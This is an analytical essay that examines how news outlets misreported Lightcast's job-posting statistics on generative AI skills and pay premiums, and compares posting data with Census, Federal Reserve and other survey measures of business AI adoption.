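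Hatton and Lowney expected agentic AI to spread as they said generative AI had, from engineering to marketing and operations. Lightcast's three-way split does not show that pattern for generative AI. IT, which includes generative AI engineers, increased its share of generative AI postings from 46% in 2022 to 63% in 2024, although the 2022 figures include older skills, which makes this a poor test.

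They attributed 93% of "AI adoption" to existing occupations in early 2026. Those occupations include software developers, so the figure covers many people who build AI as well as people who only use it, and it isn't a measure of users alone either.

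## How the press used the figures and what they say about AI adoption

### The 1,848% and 800% figures in the press

When Lightcast announced the 1,848% rise in October 2023, it warned that generative AI "remains comparatively small". HR Dive's *Demand for generative AI skills has exploded 1,848% since 2022* (2023) has the percentage in its headline and the warning in its third paragraph, beside the much larger count for machine learning. Recruiting News Network left the warning out of its short item but gave the total for all AI postings, from which a careful reader could tell how few involved generative AI. Business Insider reported the count of 10,113, which gives a better sense of scale than the percentage.

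HR Dive also wrote that the roughly 10,000 postings had appeared since December 2022. Business Insider dated them to 2023, which is more likely, because starting in December 2022 would count that month in both of the totals being compared.

The description of the 800% figure changed more on its way into the news. In its July 2025 report, Lightcast counted postings for jobs outside IT that mentioned a skill from the Generative AI cluster, and found about nine times as many in 2024 as in 2022. Lightcast (2025) described this in its press release as 800% growth in "generative AI roles across non-tech industries". That wording confuses occupations with industries. It also treats every posting that mentions such a skill as a generative AI role, even one that only lists ChatGPT as a plus.

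In Fortune, Paoli and Lichtenberg's (2025) *AI is driving mass layoffs in tech, but it’s boosting salaries* correctly described the 800% figure as the rise since 2022 in postings outside IT that mentioned generative AI. Quartz's *AI skills now add $18,000 to your salary, new study says* reported that generative AI roles had grown 800% "in some industries", but the figure covers all jobs outside IT taken together. Invezz's *AI skills boom* incorrectly dated the growth from 2023, which it also gave as the year of ChatGPT's launch. The cluster's share of US postings grew only about four-fold between 2023 and 2024, so the true rise from 2023 was probably far below 800%.

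Entrepreneur changed both the starting date of the growth and what was counted. In *You Can Get Paid $18,000 More a Year By Adding AI Skills*, Shibu (2025) dated the growth from November 2022. Lightcast had encouraged this by writing in its report that generative AI grew 800% "since ChatGPT's launch", but the base is the whole of 2022, nearly all of it before the launch. The summary at the top of Shibu's article also applied the 800% to all AI skills, which Lightcast's own table rules out. The largest proportional rise outside IT was in design, media and writing, where the share of postings with an AI skill went from 1.78% to 3.06%. For AI postings in that field to rise 800%, its total postings would have had to grow more than five-fold.

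AI skills appeared in 14% of IT postings in 2024 and, by a rough estimate from Lightcast's totals, in about 1% of all others. Shibu and Invezz both concluded that demand for AI skills was higher outside tech, because 51% of AI postings were for jobs outside IT. Those postings were the majority because there are far more jobs outside IT.

### Two mistakes about scale

In a 2024 story for States Newsroom, a network of state news sites, Gross reported that nearly 60% of AI-related jobs in 2023 required generative AI skills. The number comes from a chart in Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index titled "Share of generative AI skills in AI job postings", which gives 59.98% for generative AI. But the chart's percentages are shares of the mentions of six generative AI skills, not of AI job postings. Those skills were mentioned 25,693 times in total, and 15,410 of those mentions, or 59.98%, were of "generative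 artificial intelligence".

Generative AI appeared in 15,410 postings, about 3% of all AI postings. The national total was about 461,000, since California's 70,630 AI postings were 15.31% of it. Machine learning appeared in roughly 40% of AI postings, so generative AI was not the most sought-after skill either. Gross's mistake is easy to understand, given the chart's title. Stanford HAI's own text was also wrong, because it described the percentages as shares of generative AI postings rather than of mentions.

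The other mistake concerns the size of the July 2025 study. Cohen (2025) wrote in *AI talent comes at a 30% salary premium* that Lightcast had analysed over 1.3 billion job postings "in 2024". According to the report's methodology, 1.3 billion is the number collected in the US since 2012. The error was easy to make because the press release left out the dates.

The figure of 1.3 billion looks too high for a count of postings without duplicates, even for the whole period. At 37 million a year, the approximate US total for 2024, thirteen years would yield about 480 million. The 1.3 billion probably includes duplicates that Lightcast later removes. The findings for 2024 are based on about 37 million postings, which is still a large sample but about a thirty-fifth of the publicized figure.

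### The 28% pay difference

Coverage of the July 2025 report focused mainly on pay. Lightcast found that postings with at least one AI skill advertised salaries 28% higher than postings with none, a gap of about $18,000 a year. For postings with two or more AI skills, the gap was 43%. The comparison covers all of the 300 or more AI skills, including robotics and autonomous driving, so it is not specific to generative AI. Advertised salaries may also differ from what employers eventually paid.

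Lightcast described the gap as a premium over "comparable roles", but mentioned no adjustment for occupation, experience, education, employer or location in its methodology. Occupation matters because about half of AI postings were in IT, compared with roughly 6% of all postings, and IT jobs tend to pay well even without AI skills. A chart in the report compares salaries within each field, which removes part of the problem, but the fields are broad. In finance, AI skills are common in postings for quantitative analysts and rare in those for accounting clerks, so the gap there probably reflects the difference in pay between the two jobs.

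It is also unclear how Lightcast calculated the 28%. If $18,000 is 28%, typical salaries were about $64,000 without AI skills and $82,000 with them. But Hatton and Lowney gave a median of $141,000 for AI postings in 2025. Pay is very unlikely to have risen that much in a year, so the two figures must come from different methods. Perhaps Lightcast averaged the gaps across fields for the report.

Many postings give no usable salary, so *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a study of Lightcast data by Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber (2026), left out wages. Lightcast acknowledged a related problem in marketing and science, where postings with one AI skill had a larger pay gap than those with two or more, and attributed it partly to small samples.

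The 28% therefore does not show how much an AI skill adds to anyone's pay, although Quartz and Entrepreneur both said so in their headlines. Paoli and Lichtenberg applied the figure only to non-tech roles, but it covers postings in every field. Cohen presented it as an extra cost to employers, under a headline that rounded it up to 30%. Lightcast had made the same claim as the headlines in its report, writing that workers with AI skills "earn 28% more than those without them" and that training offered an "immediate, quantifiable" return. Cole Napper, Lightcast's vice president of research, was more careful, acknowledging to Fortune that the research did not show where in the income range the higher-paying postings fell.

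The Dallas Fed, another regional central bank, asked firms a question closer to the one in the headlines. In its *Special Questions* (2026), Texas firms that used AI compared the wage growth of employees who used it with that of similar employees who did not. Only 7.4% of the 204 firms reported faster growth for the AI users, and 76.5% reported no such difference. This is evidence against the idea that learning to use ChatGPT is worth $18,000 a year, though it does not rule out a premium for new recruits with specialist skills.

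### From postings to adoption

In the October 2023 release, O'Kane argued that adding a skill to job descriptions often marks a move from experimenting with a technology to "a real strategic commitment", but said many organisations were still experimenting. In a fuller version of this reasoning, the Atlanta Fed said that firms need workers to develop AI and workers who can use it, so their job adverts should show demand for both if employers state the skills they want explicitly.

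Job postings are better evidence of investment in AI when they are for specialists. A company that recruits ten machine learning engineers is committing a lot of money, whereas one that adds a line about ChatGPT to a marketing job advert spends nothing by doing so, and Lightcast counts both kinds of posting.

Lightcast has also described the limits of job adverts as a measure of AI demand. Magrini (2025), in *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, listed buzzwords, skills too common to mention, employers that do not yet know which AI skills to ask for, and employers that retrain existing staff without advertising. Retraining is probably the most serious omission for a tool like ChatGPT, since a firm can give it to thousands of employees without recruiting anyone. Magrini concluded that postings are an incomplete but useful signal of where demand is heading.

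Lightcast's report, published a month later, was less careful. Because more than 80,000 postings listed generative AI skills in 2024, Lightcast wrote, "we know that more than 80,000 workers are using them". The postings don't establish that, because some of those jobs went unfilled, some appeared in the data more than once, and some of the people hired may never have used the skill. The conclusion is still true because, as Lightcast noted in the same passage, millions of people use AI although their job descriptions never mentioned it. In one survey that Liu and Webber cite, 30.1% of respondents used large language models at work in December 2024, and 45.9% did so by the following summer. Applied to the whole US workforce, either percentage amounts to tens of millions of people.

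CBS News, citing the Brookings Institution, a think tank, reported more than 80,000 generative AI postings in 2025. That appears to be Lightcast's figure for 2024, since the count had roughly doubled by 2025. CBS News also reported 3,780 postings for 2010, which must come from older skills in Lightcast's generative AI cluster.

### The Federal Reserve comparison

Liu and Webber tested whether AI adoption was reducing recruitment. They used Lightcast postings and the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses and contacts each one every 12 weeks. Their data ran from September 2023 to November 2025.

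They measured adoption in 72 industries by the percentage of surveyed businesses that used AI or planned to, and in about 1.05 million firms by the share of each firm's earlier postings that asked for experience with AI or machine learning. They then checked whether higher adoption predicted more or fewer postings 1, 3, 6 and 12 months later.

It made almost no difference. Seven of the eight industry estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other was positive. Among individual firms, the largest estimate for the full sample was 0.082, meaning that a firm whose earlier postings all asked for AI would later post about 8% more jobs than one whose postings never did. But only 1.6% of postings asked for AI, so the effect at the average level was:

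0.082 × 0.016 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Liu and Webber treated this as no effect, and warned that even the small positive link was probably not causal. They looked only at each firm's total postings, so their results do not rule out losses in particular occupations.

Liu and Webber found that 5.5% of firms had posted an AI-related job in 2025, while 10% of surveyed businesses had used AI. They therefore described asking for AI skills as a "particularly intensive form of AI use", which is unlikely to represent the typical firm. The Indeed Hiring Lab found a similar share in its own data, where almost 6% of firms had a posting that mentioned AI by the end of 2025, up from about 2% in 2018. Half of the 1% of firms with the most postings had one, but few smaller firms did.

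The 5.5% covers firms that advertise online and counts a posting at any time in the year, while the 10% comes from a sample of all employers asked about the past two weeks. The two figures therefore don't show that postings detect 55% of adopters. Liu and Webber also did not match the survey answers to individual firms' postings, so some firms that advertised for AI skills may have told the Census Bureau that they did not use AI.

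### How surveys measure AI use

The 10% also depends on the wording of the survey. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", which could exclude an accountant who drafts emails with ChatGPT. It then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions". *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the first result as 17.3%. The broader question widens the gap between using AI and advertising for it from about two-fold to three-fold.

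The rate had reached 24.6% by the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026. The Census Bureau then changed the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traced this change to a presidential executive order. The new name seems to have made little difference so far, as the rate was 24.2% and then 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November.

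All these rates count each firm equally, regardless of size. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in spring 2026, and Willison's average of six surveys put the figure at 40.7% by October. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of all firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

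The Dallas Fed's rate is much higher. Two-thirds of the firms in its May 2026 survey of 313 Texas executives were using AI, up from 59% a year earlier. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) put the rate at 40% two years before. The Dallas Fed asked "Is your firm currently using AI?", with no two-week limit. Most of the use it found was limited to trials or a small share of staff, and only 43 firms, about one in seven of those surveyed, had many employees using AI regularly.

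*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate, 69%, among firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. But the executives surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

| Source | What it measured | Period | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Webber | Posted at least one AI-related job | 2025 | 5.5% |
| Census survey | Used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | 2025 | 10% |
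| Census survey | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | To 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census survey | The same, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence" | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| Dallas Fed | Currently uses AI (Texas) | May 2026 | About 67% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Actively uses AI (four countries) | Published in 2026 | 69% |

Job postings can mislead about whether AI adoption is rising or falling, as well as about its level. In 2023 the AI share of US postings fell, but Gross noted that the proportion of organisations using AI rose from 50% to 55% in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Recruitment depends on the job market, and a firm can start using AI during a hiring freeze.

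Healthcare is another sector where job postings and AI use don't match. AI skills appeared in only 0.37% of postings for healthcare jobs in 2024, yet 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the autumn of 2026, more than the national average. The years differ, and the survey covers whole businesses rather than medical occupations. But the gap is too large for those differences to explain all of it, and a clinic can adopt AI without requiring its nurses to have AI skills.

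### Lightcast's interest and the value of postings

Lightcast sells the data and has a reason to make demand for AI skills look urgent. Its July 2025 report contains advertisements for Talent Transform, which helps employers define the skills for each job, and Skillabi, which compares college courses with employers' needs. The Talent Transform advertisement repeats the 28% premium. In the conclusion, Lightcast warns that time to gain an early advantage is running out and invites readers to "Start with Lightcast". This doesn't make the counts wrong, and it is reassuring that Indeed found a similar share of firms advertising for AI skills. The wording is more of a problem, because it presents a mention of a skill as a requirement and a difference in advertised pay as a return on training.

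Central bank economists keep using Lightcast's data because it has advantages over surveys. One is speed, though this helps most against slower official statistics, since the Census Bureau now publishes a new survey every two weeks. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, compared jobs' exposure to AI using government employment data for 2024 and Lightcast vacancies for January 2026.

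The greater advantage of Lightcast's data is their detail. The Census survey can show that a quarter of businesses use AI, but not that demand for retrieval-augmented generation is growing faster than demand for prompt engineering, or that Deloitte is looking for people who know either. The data also let Liu and Webber follow recruitment by a million firms month by month, which would be very expensive to do with a survey.
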